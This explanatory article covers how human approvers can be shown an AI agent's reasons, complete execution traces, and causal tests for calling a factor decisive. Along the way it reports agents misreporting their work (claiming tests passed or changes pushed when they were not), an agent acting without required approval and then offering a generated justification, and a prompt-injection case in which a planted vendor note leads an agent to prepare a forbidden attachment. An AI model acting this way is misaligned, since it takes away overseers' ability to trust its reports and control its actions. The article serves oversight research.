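# Showing human approvers why an AI agent decided: the decisive factor and the complete trace

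## What an approver sees, and why the reason is harder to show than the outcome

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. The model itself only produces text. Software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or sending a payment, and returns the results to the model as more text. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses "agent" in this sense, for systems that combine language models with ordinary software to call and execute external tools.

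Some of these actions are costly or hard to undo, so developers often make the agent stop and ask a person before taking them. The person who allows or refuses the action is the approver, and what the approver is shown at that point is the approval request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them pause in this way.

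An approver who sees what an agent proposes will often also want to know why. Developers can show the decisive factor, which is the one consideration that settled the outcome, or the complete trace, which is the ordered record of everything the agent read, did and wrote before proposing the action. Both are harder to show well than the proposed action.

### How a run unfolds and where it stops

A run starts with an instruction from a user. The model reads it together with the developer's standing instructions and writes a tool call. The software executes the call and appends the result, then the model reads the longer text and writes the next call, and this repeats until the model produces a final answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studies Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that makes most of this visible. Its users see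 a plan they can edit, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and a live view of the browser with stored screenshots. The agent has to ask the user before it takes an action it cannot reverse.

When an action needs approval, the agent pauses after the model chooses the action and before the software executes it. In a developer guide from OpenAI, a support agent has a tool for cancelling customers' orders, which the developer has marked as needing approval. When told to cancel order 123, the model chooses to call the tool, but the run halts until someone approves or rejects the call. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide adds that the run later resumes from the same saved state. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for company software, specifies that such a saved state should hold the tool's name, its parameters, the people or objects those parameters refer to, and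 a risk assessment. After approval, the software restores this state and continues exactly where it stopped, so the parameters cannot change while the approver decides.

Approvers can usually do more than answer yes or no. LangChain, whose software many developers use to build agents, lets them approve a tool call unchanged, edit it, reject it with feedback, or reply directly when the call is a question for the user.

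### What a typical request contains

Most approval requests are short. The sample terminal prompt in Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* guide consists of the line "Tool 'delete_files' requires human approval", the tool's input and a yes-or-no choice. The example in LangChain's *HITLRequest* reference page has a tool for sending email, an address, a subject line and the description "Please review the email before sending", which would fit any email. In the expense example of Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, the entry on the approver's pending list has fields for an identifier, an amount, a description, the requester and the time, but none for the agent's reason, though a developer could add one. The example does store the approver's reason for the decision, which is passed as an argument for a rejection and is always "Expense approved" for an approval.

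Commercial products range more widely. Wang and colleagues sort them by how much they display, from bare prompts that ask whether to allow an action and raw command text to previews of changed files, abstract plans, and summaries that expand into detail. They find the richer forms mostly for file edits and whole plans. The usual prompt is a raw command on one line. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain-language summary, a colour showing how reversible the action is, and an expandable panel explaining why the agent proposed it, with relevant reasoning and earlier steps. Even in this layout, the approver has to click to see the reason for the action.

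In this invented example, a company's accounts agent is processing a supplier's invoice for €48,000. It can pay the invoice or hold it for checking, and it asks permission to pay. Three factors favour payment: the invoice matches the order, the supplier has a clean history, and a discount expires today. The one factor against payment is that the supplier's bank details changed last week. The supplier may simply have changed banks, but thieves also send new bank details shortly before a payment is due in order to divert it.

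A conventional request for this payment would look roughly like this.

| Element | What the approver sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Pay invoice | The call the model wrote |
| Target | €48,000 to a numbered bank account | The arguments of that call |
| Short description | "Pay supplier invoice, matched to order" | A developer's template, or text from the model |

All three favourable factors could be false, or irrelevant to what the agent did, and the first two rows would not change.

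### An event and a claim

If the approver says yes, the bank's records will soon show that €48,000 went to a certain account at a certain time. Anyone with access can compare the amount and account number with those in the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which agent software executed something other than what the user had approved. A person who has both records can find such a mismatch because they disagree. For the same reason, Hossain and colleagues want the screen to take the tool, the file and the recipient from an independent recorder instead of the agent's paraphrase, with a fresh check if the arguments change after review.

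The short description is less certain. Although the account number is on record, "Pay supplier invoice" also implies that the account belongs to the supplier. That is an inference, and last week's change puts it in doubt.

Now suppose the agent adds that it proposes payment *because* the invoice matches the order. This implies that without the match the agent would have held the invoice, or at least would have been more likely to, but no such run exists. The trace can show that the agent looked up the order, along with the supplier's history, the discount terms and the bank details. But a fact that changed the decision leaves the same kind of entry as one that made no difference. To support the stated reason, someone has to set the test a factor must pass to count as decisive, then change a factor and let the agent decide again.

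A reason may also be spread across several places. Hossain and colleagues describe an agent that has to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. It reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Later it asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. The action is forbidden because the attachment contains rows, copied several steps earlier, that the user's initial restriction bars the agent from sending. No single line of the trace shows that connection. Smaller decisive steps are even easier to miss. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people use Magentic-UI to compare annual passes with day tickets at an aquarium, the agent in several runs could not find the youth price, so it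 estimated one and used the estimate in its answer.

The reason for a decision also depends on which alternative the approver has in mind, called the contrast. If the approver asks why the agent would pay rather than hold, it might cite the match with the order. If the question is why it would pay today rather than next week, it should cite the discount. If the question is why the money is going to this account rather than the one the company used last year, the answer is the changed bank details, which also count against paying. All of these answers are true of the same run, so a screen with room for only one reason may answer a different question from the one the approver has in mind. Participants in a later study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had contrastive questions like these. They wanted to know why the agent had done some things and not others, and one became annoyed while reading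 its justifications and wondered, "why didn't you do that?"

Finally, the reason an approver sees is usually more text from the model that made the decision. Michael and Roesner found an example while testing five commercial agents in the early summer of 2026. They had set the Claude chatbot to require approval for an email tool, but it created a draft without asking. The browser's console recorded the call with the tag `approvalRequired: false`. When they asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. The tag records what the software did, while the answer is text the model produced on request. That answer may be correct, but a model can give a plausible reason that is not faithful, meaning that it does not report what produced the decision.

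Software developers who work with agents describe a similar split. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee claimed to understand only the output and "only observable things", and to have no real grasp of what went on underneath. In the survey, 73.0% believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, yet 62.6% reported doubts about the actions agents claimed to be taking. Both figures are self-assessments, and respondents probably overestimated how well they understood their agents.

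Some of these difficulties are easier to solve than others. Developers choose whether the reason comes from the same model, and they could instead draw it from reruns or an independent recorder. Software can gather scattered steps and prompt the approver to specify which contrast matters. The claim about unobserved alternatives is a harder problem, because even a complete record of what happened does not show what would have happened otherwise.

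### Do people do any better?

One may object that people cannot fully explain their own decisions either. A human clerk who wanted to pay the same invoice would say it was because the invoice matched the order. Like the agent's explanation, hers would imply that she would have decided differently if it hadn't matched, which nobody observed. She might not know whether the expiring discount had swayed her. Companies act on such explanations every day, so demanding more from software looks like a double standard.

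It is true that no approver should hold out for a complete explanation from a person or a program. But a manager usually has more to go on than the clerk's explanation. He has watched her handle other invoices, he can question her about the bank details and check whether her answers are consistent, and she could lose her job for making up a reason. An agent's explanation comes with much less support, and approvers have to judge such explanations often. Wang and colleagues estimate that a single coding task, such as reworking a login module, can trigger dozens of approval prompts.

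An agent's reasons can, at least in principle, be tested in a way that a clerk's cannot, by returning to the moment before the decision and changing one fact. The OpenAI and *Agent-First Tool API* designs save a run at the approval gate so that it can be resumed later. From a saved point like that, an engineer could restore the old bank details, let the agent decide again many times, and count how often it still proposes to pay. This procedure, called resampling, needs the same model and the same inputs, which a company may not have kept, and neither design is meant for it. The objection therefore justifies accepting a less complete explanation from an agent, but not weaker evidence, and the agent's own account of its reason is still only a starting point for checking.

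### Would the consequences be enough?

Another, more sweeping objection is that an approver does not need the reason at all, because she is deciding whether to allow an act, and the act will have the same effects whatever led the agent to propose it.

Hossain and colleagues have built an approval screen close to this idea. For the auditor case, it quotes the user's restriction and shows the pending transfer. A statement above the buttons says that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass that file to the auditor. A recorder produces this statement without ever relying on the agent's account of itself. The statement doesn't explain why the agent is trying to send the file, but the reviewer has enough information to refuse. Practitioners already tend to focus on what an agent could do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% were more comfortable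 granting read-only access than other permissions, and 81.3% were more willing when the agent's reach was clearly bounded. The interviews suggest that people also consider whether they could undo the damage.

The objection is considerably stronger in the case of the payment. If the approver says yes, €48,000 will certainly go to a numbered account, but whether it reaches the supplier or a thief depends on whether the new bank details are genuine. That is a fact about the supplier, and she can check it by calling a phone number the company had on file before the change. She therefore needs to see the change even if the agent gave it no weight. A truthful report of only the decisive factor, such as the match with the order, would leave the change out.

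But a description of the consequences is not always enough for the approver. The auditor screen works because the user had set a rule, summary totals only, and a reader can check the stated effect against it. The accounts department may have no rule about recent changes of bank details, so somebody must decide which of the many facts in a run belong in the description. The agent's reasons help here. If it relied on the supplier's clean history, the approver can notice that all of that history concerns payments to the old account.

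Approvers may also not see how a request fits the task. In the same survey, 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that did not align with the task. When an agent wants to delete something, one interviewee asks "why do you want to delete this?" and, if the answer is good, prefers to delete it personally. The interviewee already understands the consequence of the deletion and wants to know its purpose. An approval request should therefore start with the action's effects and the facts that determine them, and it should also give the reason when the effects are uncertain or the action seems out of place.

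### Three readers

An approver reads the agent's explanation before the agent acts, while she can still prevent the action. She wants to know whether to pay or hold, and what might justify a refusal. She has little time. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents admitted that they sometimes cut short or skip reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or volume. Because she has not yet decided, a misleading reason can sway her. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw people accept wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable.

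The person affected, in the invented case the supplier, may never see a screen. If the company holds the invoice, the supplier wants to know why it was not paid and what would release the money, perhaps a signed confirmation of the new account. The complete trace is a poor answer because it is long and may expose other suppliers' prices or the company's own controls. A single factor works well if it is true and the supplier can act on it. *Agent-First Tool API* comes close to providing this by returning a refusal with the approver's rationale, which the agent can pass on to its user. But the user who set the task is often not the person affected, and a message to the accounts department does not reach the supplier.

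An investigator starts work after the agent has acted, for example after money has gone to the wrong account, so she already knows the outcome. She has days to examine a decision the approver made in seconds. She wants to know at which step the run went wrong and whether anyone could have caught it, so she needs the complete trace, the request as the approver saw it, and the approver's answer. A single stated factor is of little use to her except as another claim to test. In the survey, 57.9% of practitioners wanted persistent information or audit logs, and one interviewee asked for every command to be logged to provide an audit trail. Another recalled an agent whose visible reasoning disappeared once it had produced its final answer, which is a problem for an investigator because she can use only what the software saved at the time.

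## Recording the complete trace

An approver or investigator can check a stated reason only against what the software saved during the run. To rerun the decision, an engineer has to restore the agent to its state just before it decided, which requires more than a list of the tools it called.

### What to save, and what a rerun needs

The most important thing to record is the exact text the model received when it made the decision. This includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and any earlier tool calls and results still in the text. In long runs, software often trims or summarises older material, so the full history can differ from what the model received.

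A model can also receive different instructions from the ones its developer intended to send. Jain and Agrawal (2026), two Amazon engineers, give an example in their talk *Why Are Your AI's Decisions Hard to Explain?* One afternoon, the accuracy of a system that passed documents through three models dropped from 95% to 65%. The teams responsible for the second and third models found nothing wrong with them. The first model had received an outdated prompt after a cache refresh and had classified an invoice as a contract. The story comes from a vendor's slides, but it shows why the record should contain the prompt the model received.

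According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers using the company's Claude models, the service silently turns off reasoning for a request if the developer switches the reasoning setting partway through a turn. A log of requested settings would not show this, so the record should also include the provider's responses.

| What to save | In the payment case | Needed to rerun the decision? |
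|---|---|---|
| Exact input to the model, with settings | Instructions, tool descriptions and everything the agent had read | Yes |
| Tool results as returned | The order, the supplier's history, the discount terms and the bank details | Yes, if they arrived before the decision |
| Encrypted reasoning from earlier steps | Whatever the model worked out while reading those records | Yes, if the model had access to it |
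| Model version | The dated name of the version | Yes |
| Tool arguments as sent | The amount and the account number | Earlier calls, yes; the proposed payment serves as the comparison |
| Policy in force | The rule, if any, on changed bank details | Only if the model read it |
| Source of each document | Who sent the new bank details, and from which address | Only if the model read it |

The trace should record the dated model version because a provider can change the model behind a general name. It should also record the company's policy and the agent's sources, even when a rerun doesn't need them. An investigator who finds that the agent ignored a rule has to know whether the company had that rule at the time. If the new bank details came in an email, the sender's address may be more useful to her than anything in the message. Software should also save a copy of each document, since a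 link may later lead to a different version, and note which documents went into any file the agent built.

The encrypted reasoning is easy to overlook. Many models write out some reasoning before they call a tool. Providers return it to the developer in encrypted form, and the developer's software sends it back with the tool's result so that the model can continue. Anthropic requires developers to return it unchanged, Google's Gemini documentation requires the same for tool calls, and OpenAI lets models reuse it only within the same model family. A company that saves only the readable text therefore cannot fully restore the agent's state. The company also cannot edit the encrypted reasoning. If an engineer restores the old bank details for a rerun, the reasoning from an earlier step may still refer to the new ones, so she may have to restart from before the agent first read the new details.

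### Why the agent should not keep the record

The software that executes an agent's calls can record each one as it happens, with its arguments and result. The agent has no part in writing this log, whereas if a developer asked it what it did, the answer would be more generated text. Jain and Agrawal describe an agent that confirmed a refund to a customer although no refund had been issued. The engineers worked backwards through the trace and found that the agent had read the wrong customer's record in its second turn.

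Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of an agent's work its own summaries mention. They studied 5,851 sessions, containing 355,942 tool calls, in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. For each session, they compared the agent's final message with the log of executed calls. On average, the message referred to 9.4% of the actions.

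Much of this gap comes from length. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so even the best choice of claims would have left out most of the log. The measure also gives every action equal weight, so reading a file counts as much as deleting a folder. Only 0.3% of the calls matched a pattern for irreversible commands, and a report could mention all of them and still score badly. The figure shows that summaries cannot replace the log, but it does not show that they omit what an approver most needs.

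In another test, the researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, such as reading, writing or running a command. When they compared the list with the log, the average F1 score was 0.202, where 1 is a perfect match and both missing and invented items lower the score.

Some individual cases are more worrying than the averages. One agent reported "All tests pass", but its log contained only file reads and text searches through the test files, with no test runs. Another claimed to have pushed its changes to a shared server when it had only checked their status. The study does not establish how common such false claims are. The researchers used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim. The model agreed with their own reading on only 56% of 99 claims and was usually too generous to the agent, so they drew no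 conclusion from its verdicts.

They also asked whether reports drift towards what the agent had planned to do. They reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of action types and calculated

repair = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|

where R is the report, P the plan and L the log, |R| is the number of steps in the report, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of steps that two records share in the same order. A positive value means that the report fits the plan better than it fits what happened. Across 2,327 sessions the median was zero, but the value rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.548.

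Part of that correlation is built into the formula. The value can be positive only when an agent departs from its plan, because if the agent carries out the whole plan in order, the log contains every planned step and the report can't fit the plan better than the log does. Still, where agents had departed furthest, the typical report did fit the abandoned plan better than the log did, which the formula does not require. In the payment case, this would be an agent that planned to confirm the bank details, never did so, and then described the payment as if it had.

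All of these sessions involved coding, and the reports came after the work was finished. An approval request comes earlier and usually concerns a single action, but it often includes text from the same kind of source. An execution log lets the approver's software check that text before displaying it.

### Checking the agent's actions against the evidence

Such a log can be far too long to read while a payment waits for approval. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti et al., 2026) proposes a five-step method to search it for one kind of fault, in which the agent treats something as settled when nothing in the trace settles it.

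1. Software converts the raw log into a standard sequence of steps and labels each item as, for example, a tool input, a tool output, an error or a reflection. This keeps what the agent wrote apart from what came back from outside.
2. A language model splits the goal into requirements, each of which someone could check separately. "The invoice matches the order" would be one.
3. At each step, the language model judges from the agent's next action whether the agent is treating each requirement as met. It also looks for evidence that the requirement is met. In both cases it has to cite the relevant place in the trace.
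4. Ordinary code rejects citations of items that do not exist or are of the wrong type. An optional check asks whether the cited text really implies the requirement.
5. Code then compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence and assigns a label. A language model turns the labelled report into a short explanation and may use nothing outside the report.

The method records two kinds of evidence separately. Internal evidence is text the agent wrote, such as its notes or tool inputs. External evidence is what tools and other systems returned. Each requirement gets one yes-or-no value for internal evidence, one for external evidence and one for the agent's behaviour, which makes eight possible labels. The examples below use the requirement that the supplier has confirmed its new bank details.

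| Label | Acts as if met? | Internal evidence? | External evidence? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully Grounded | Yes | Yes | Yes | Proposes payment; its notes and a tool result both contain the confirmation |
| Self Grounded | Yes | Yes | No | Proposes payment; only its own notes call the details confirmed |
| Externally Grounded | Yes | No | Yes | Proposes payment; a tool result contains the confirmation |
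| Genuine Gap | No | No | No | Holds the invoice; nothing confirms the details |
| Ungrounded | Yes | No | No | Proposes payment; nothing confirms the details |
| Missed Internal Evidence | No | Yes | No | Still treats the details as unconfirmed, despite its own notes |
| Missed External Evidence | No | No | Yes | Still treats the details as unconfirmed, despite a tool result |
| Missed Recognition | No | Yes | Yes | Still treats the details as unconfirmed, despite both |

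Vineis and colleagues class the first four as concordant, meaning that behaviour and evidence agree, and the last four as mismatches.

The researchers tested the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions using tools such as web search, a calculator and a PDF reader. The questions came from two public test sets, GAIA and HotpotQA, and the traces from three agent designs. For 32 of the traces, a human annotator built the same kind of structured report directly from the log. The researchers then counted how many of the annotator's entries the automatic report reproduced. A wrong citation or a missed change made the whole entry wrong.

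The method scored 0.816 on average. The same language model scored 0.061 when it had to fill in the whole report from a single prompt, and 74% of those reports scored zero. The strict scoring probably accounts for some of the low score, because entries with a wrong citation earn nothing, even in an otherwise sensible report. But the same rule applied to both approaches, so the comparison is good evidence for working through the trace in small, checked steps.

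The full method also improved the short explanations. Human raters judged 97% of its explanations satisfactory overall, compared with 31% of the explanations a model wrote directly from the trace. They rejected 46% of the direct explanations outright as unfaithful to the trace. The full method never failed to produce an explanation, but direct prompting failed for 99 of the 548 traces after 20 attempts each, partly because some traces exceeded the service's input limit.

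At an average score of 0.816, nearly one entry in five was missing or wrong. For a run with ten steps and five requirements, that would be about nine errors among 50 entries. The score was lowest, 0.644, for an existing set of traces that mostly recorded the agent's reasoning and contained no explicit calls to outside tools. Vineis and colleagues also do not report separately how often the mismatch labels were right. An approver would want to know how many unsupported actions the method misses and how many sound ones it flags, but the overall score shows neither.

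### The new bank details

The accounts agent proposes to pay into the new account as if the supplier had confirmed the change, but no outside evidence supports that assumption. If the agent's notes don't support it either, the label is Ungrounded, and software could put a warning at the top of the approval request. Vineis and colleagues designed their method for finished runs, but the check could run before the approver decides, because the proposed payment is already in the trace when the agent pauses.

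If the agent had written "bank details verified" in its notes or in the memo field of the payment call, the method would count that as internal evidence. The label would change to Self Grounded, which the method treats as concordant, and the warning would disappear. An agent's notes may be enough to show that it converted a currency, since anyone can repeat the calculation, but they can't establish a fact about the supplier. A company that uses the method for approvals should therefore treat Self Grounded as a mismatch whenever the requirement concerns the outside world.

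The email announcing the new account reached the agent through a tool, so it is external evidence, even if a thief wrote it. Under a loose requirement such as "the supplier has provided its new bank details", the payment would count as Externally Grounded. A better requirement is that someone at the supplier confirmed the change through a contact the company already had on file. To check that, the software needs the source of each message as well as its content.

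The requirement might also be missing from the list. In the evaluation, the language model drew up all requirements from the user's goal before the first step. Someone who asks an agent to process an invoice probably won't mention bank details, and the agent learns of the change only during the run. The method can also add requirements during the run, but Vineis and colleagues did not test this. A safer source would be the company's payment policy, which can establish before the agent starts that any changed account must be confirmed.

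### What even a complete trace leaves out

A trace has no entry for an option the agent never considered. If the accounts agent never thought of asking someone to phone the supplier, the log won't show whether that was possible. Jain and Agrawal advise developers to record the options an agent considered and rejected, but this captures only what the model put into words. A saved list of available tools helps a little more, because it shows an investigator what the agent could have done.

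An execution log can record a search that found nothing, but developers who want shorter logs may drop such entries. An entry that is kept still does not show why the search found nothing. The agent may have searched the right mailbox and found no confirmation, or it may have misspelled the supplier's name. The labels of Vineis and colleagues do not distinguish these cases from each other or from not searching at all. An agent that then pays without other evidence is labeled Ungrounded in all three. An approver would probably respond differently to each, so the approval request should show what the agent searched for and where.

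The trace also omits the computation inside the model, though it contains the text that went in and the text that came out.

The main providers do not release a model's written reasoning in full, so it does not fill this gap. Anthropic offers no setting that returns the raw reasoning. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on recent models they have to request it, because the text field is empty by default. On several of these models, a prompt that tries to draw out the reasoning in the ordinary answer may be refused.

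The June 2026 version of OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* likewise states that the company's service does not return the reasoning text, though it describes an optional summary. An earlier OpenAI article about the o3 and o4-mini models, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, gave safety as the reason for showing users only summaries. Google also provides only a summary, if the developer turns it on, and *Gemini thinking* warns that this summary may be empty. A company that needs the raw text can use a model it runs itself. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how software can return the full reasoning of OpenAI's openly released models, and notes that OpenAI's hosted models do not offer this.

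Some users have found that their logs lack the agent's reasoning. In the blog post *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the stored logs of Anthropic's coding agent to read its reasoning and finding a 600-character encrypted signature but no text. In the forum post *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent reports that it began returning empty placeholders instead of summaries in July 2026, although OpenAI's service for developers still supplied them. These are individual reports, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a similar pattern in the sessions they studied. Only 11.5% contained any reasoning entry, and the median entry was 40 characters long.

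Developers who want readable reasoning in the trace have to request it before the run, since they can't decrypt the saved signature afterwards. They should also label the reasoning as a summary and name the provider's setting. Otherwise an investigator may think an empty field means the model did no reasoning, or mistake another model's paraphrase for the agent's own words.

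## Deciding what "decisive" means

The trace of the payment run shows which facts the agent read, but not which of them settled the decision. Calling a fact decisive requires a test, and philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several. The tests can disagree about the same decision, and the result of each depends on which alternative the decision is compared with, as in "pay rather than hold".

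### Pay rather than what?

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. One of his main findings is that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, even if they don't say what. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives an example. "Because he was thirsty" is a good explanation of why Elmo drank water rather than nothing, but a bad explanation of why he drank water rather than tea, since tea would also have quenched his thirst. A better answer to the second question is that he hates tea.

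The philosopher Peter Lipton turned this into a condition, which Miller quotes. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one has to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. This is often much easier than explaining P completely. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Having six legs fully explains why the program chose "beetle" rather than "spider", even though it isn't enough to make an animal a beetle, since flies have six legs too.

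Approvers will often just ask "why?" without naming an alternative. For an approval request, the alternative they most likely have in mind is the other action the agent could have proposed at that point, which in the payment case is to hold the invoice. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) observes that people tend to compare things that are already similar, so they are more likely to ask why a bird is a crow and not a magpie than why it is a crow and not an emu. If software instead read the question as "why pay rather than not pay?", it would have to list every cause, as Lipton showed. "Not paying" covers holding the invoice, paying it next week, paying half of it, or asking the supplier for a new one, and each of these needs a different answer.

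*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) measured how much shorter an explanation gets when it only covers why an agent did one thing instead of another. BDI agents are programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, so software can read their reasons directly from the plan, which is impossible with a language model. In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card on the way to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six factors, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out of her office. When asked why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the agent needs only two factors: it has a card, and it prefers to use its own. Across 1,000 randomly generated plans, full explanations kept growing with the size of the problem, while the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full one had about ten factors.

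People did not always prefer shorter explanations. Winikoff showed 104 participants six decisions by a pancake robot and a rescue drone. They preferred the contrastive explanation for two decisions and the full one for two others, with no significant difference for the other two. People who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who received full ones, but not significantly more than people who received no explanation. Winikoff suspects that some explanations drew the wrong contrast. One explained why the robot had flipped a pancake by one method rather than another, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip and did not answer anyone who wondered why the robot had flipped it at all.

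An approver chooses between two or more actions, so her why-questions nearly always have a contrast. Some philosophers doubt that every why-question does. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber recognise plain questions, often asked out of curiosity, that are answered by an unbroken chain of causes. An investigator reconstructing a bad payment may well want that chain.

### Testing a payment that needs five points

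Suppose the agent decides whether to pay by adding up points. The match with the order is worth 3, the clean history 2 and the discount 2, and the agent pays if the total reaches 5. We leave out the bank details for now. With a known rule, we can see exactly where the tests differ. A language model has no rule like this that anyone can read, so engineers have to estimate how it responds by rerunning its decisions.

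The but-for test asks whether the outcome would have been different without the factor. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) traces the idea to David Hume and calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury law. All three factors together give 7 points, so the agent pays. Without the match, the total is 4 and the agent holds. Removing only the history or only the discount leaves 5 points and the agent still pays, so only the match passes the test.

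A real agent may decide differently on a second run even if nothing has changed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore compares how often an outcome occurs with and without a change. The conclusion "it would have held" then becomes "it would have held much more often", and whoever runs the test must decide how much more often is enough.

A minimal sufficient set is a group of factors that is enough for the outcome but would not be enough if any member were removed. There are two here, one made up of the match and the history, and the other of the match and the discount. A related legal test counts a factor as a cause if some set of actual events is sufficient with it but would not be sufficient without it. All three factors pass. Halpern objects that this test never defines "sufficient". In his example, a poisoned cup of tea kills the drinker only if she is not immune, has not taken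 an antidote, and so on, with no obvious end to the list of conditions. The points rule avoids this problem because it defines what is enough, but anyone applying the test to a language model would have to state which conditions they are taking for granted.

Another approach is to find the smallest change that would flip the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes this for people affected by automated decisions. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused her loan because she earns £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if she earned £45,000. In general, the explanation gives the actual values of some variables, then other values that would have changed the result with everything else constant. Ideally, the new values are as close as possible to the actual ones. For the payment, the smallest change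 is to remove the match.

"Smallest" needs a measure, and Wachter and colleagues leave the choice open. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that different features rarely share a meaningful scale. Nobody can say how many days of discount equal one disputed delivery. The measure can matter even in the points example. If payment needed only 4 points, stopping it would mean removing any two of the three factors. All three pairs tie if we count factors, but if we count points, the smallest change is to remove the history and the discount, which together are worth only 4. Wachter and colleagues suggest that showing a person several different changes may help more than showing only the nearest one, partly because some things are easier to change than others.

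### Degrees and shares

The but-for test can fail when an outcome has more causes than it needs. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a forest while an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started the fire. The forest would still have burned without the lightning or without the match, so neither passes the test. To handle such cases, he and Judea Pearl defined X as an "actual cause" of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

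1. X and the outcome both occurred.
2. One can divide the variables into a group Z, containing X and the events that lead from it to the outcome, and a group W, containing everything else. Under some setting of W, changing X prevents the outcome. If X keeps its actual value, the outcome still occurs, even if only part of W takes the new setting and any of the events in Z return to their actual values.
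3. X includes nothing unnecessary. "Dropping a match and sneezing" does not count, because the sneeze adds nothing.

In effect, one may change other factors, within limits, to show that a given factor matters. In the payment that needs 5 points, if one removes the discount, the agent has 5 points with the clean history and 3 without it, so the decision now depends on the history. The history is therefore an actual cause, and so are the match and the discount. This agrees with the ordinary sense that all three contributed, but it doesn't help an approver who has time to read about only one.

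Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add degrees. A factor's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things one has to change before the outcome depends on that factor. If the factor is not a cause at all, its degree is 0. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner has responsibility 1, because any of those voters could have reversed the result alone. If the vote is 11 to 0, five others have to switch before one more vote matters, so each has 1/6. In the payment, the match has responsibility 1. The history and the discount each have 1/2, because one has to remove the other first.

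These numbers add up to 2 here, so they are not shares. They also don't reflect how much each factor is worth. Halpern admits that this is naive in some cases and considers giving the variables weights. Some evidence suggests that people judge responsibility in a similar way. In an experiment that Miller describes, teams won or lost depending on how accurately their members counted triangles. This measure of responsibility predicted players' ratings of each other's responsibility better than a simple but-for model did. Halpern cites later research suggesting that people also care how many ways a factor can become critical.

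The Shapley value does produce shares. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. The share of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of factors and the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of factors in the group. In the payment case, v(S) is 1 if the agent would pay with only the factors in S, and 0 if it would hold.

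The formula amounts to adding the factors one at a time in every possible order and counting how often each one takes the total to 5. Of the six possible orders, the history tips the decision only in match, history, discount, and the discount only in match, discount, history. The match tips it in the other four, so its share is 2/3, and the history and the discount get 1/6 each. Shares always add up to the difference between having every factor and having none, which here is 1. Researchers use the same calculation to rank a model's inputs and to divide responsibility for a failure among an agent's steps.

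### Why equal shares can mislead

The same three factors give very different answers if the threshold moves.

| Points needed | Passes the but-for test | Minimal sufficient sets | Responsibility: match, history, discount | Shapley share: match, history, discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | Match alone; history and discount | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 4 | None | Any two | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
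| 5 | Match | Match and history; match and discount | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 6 | All three | All three together | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

If payment needs 4 points, any two factors are enough, but if it needs 6, all three are necessary. The Shapley shares are a third each in both cases, so a screen showing "33%" beside each factor would hide the difference. That difference matters to an approver who discovers that the supplier's history is not clean after all. With a threshold of 4, the match and the discount would still be enough for the agent to propose payment, but with a threshold of 6 they would not.

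Unequal shares have the same weakness. The match gets 2/3 when payment needs 5 points and the match is necessary. It also gets 2/3 when payment needs 3 points and the match is enough by itself but not necessary. Degrees of responsibility distinguish these two cases, but they are the same for thresholds of 3 and 4.

Shares are still useful for dividing up an effect without counting any of it twice. Shah gives the example of two steps that cause a failure only in combination. If each step is tested with the other left in place, both appear fully responsible, and their effects add up to about twice the actual one. The Shapley value assigns half of the effect to each step.

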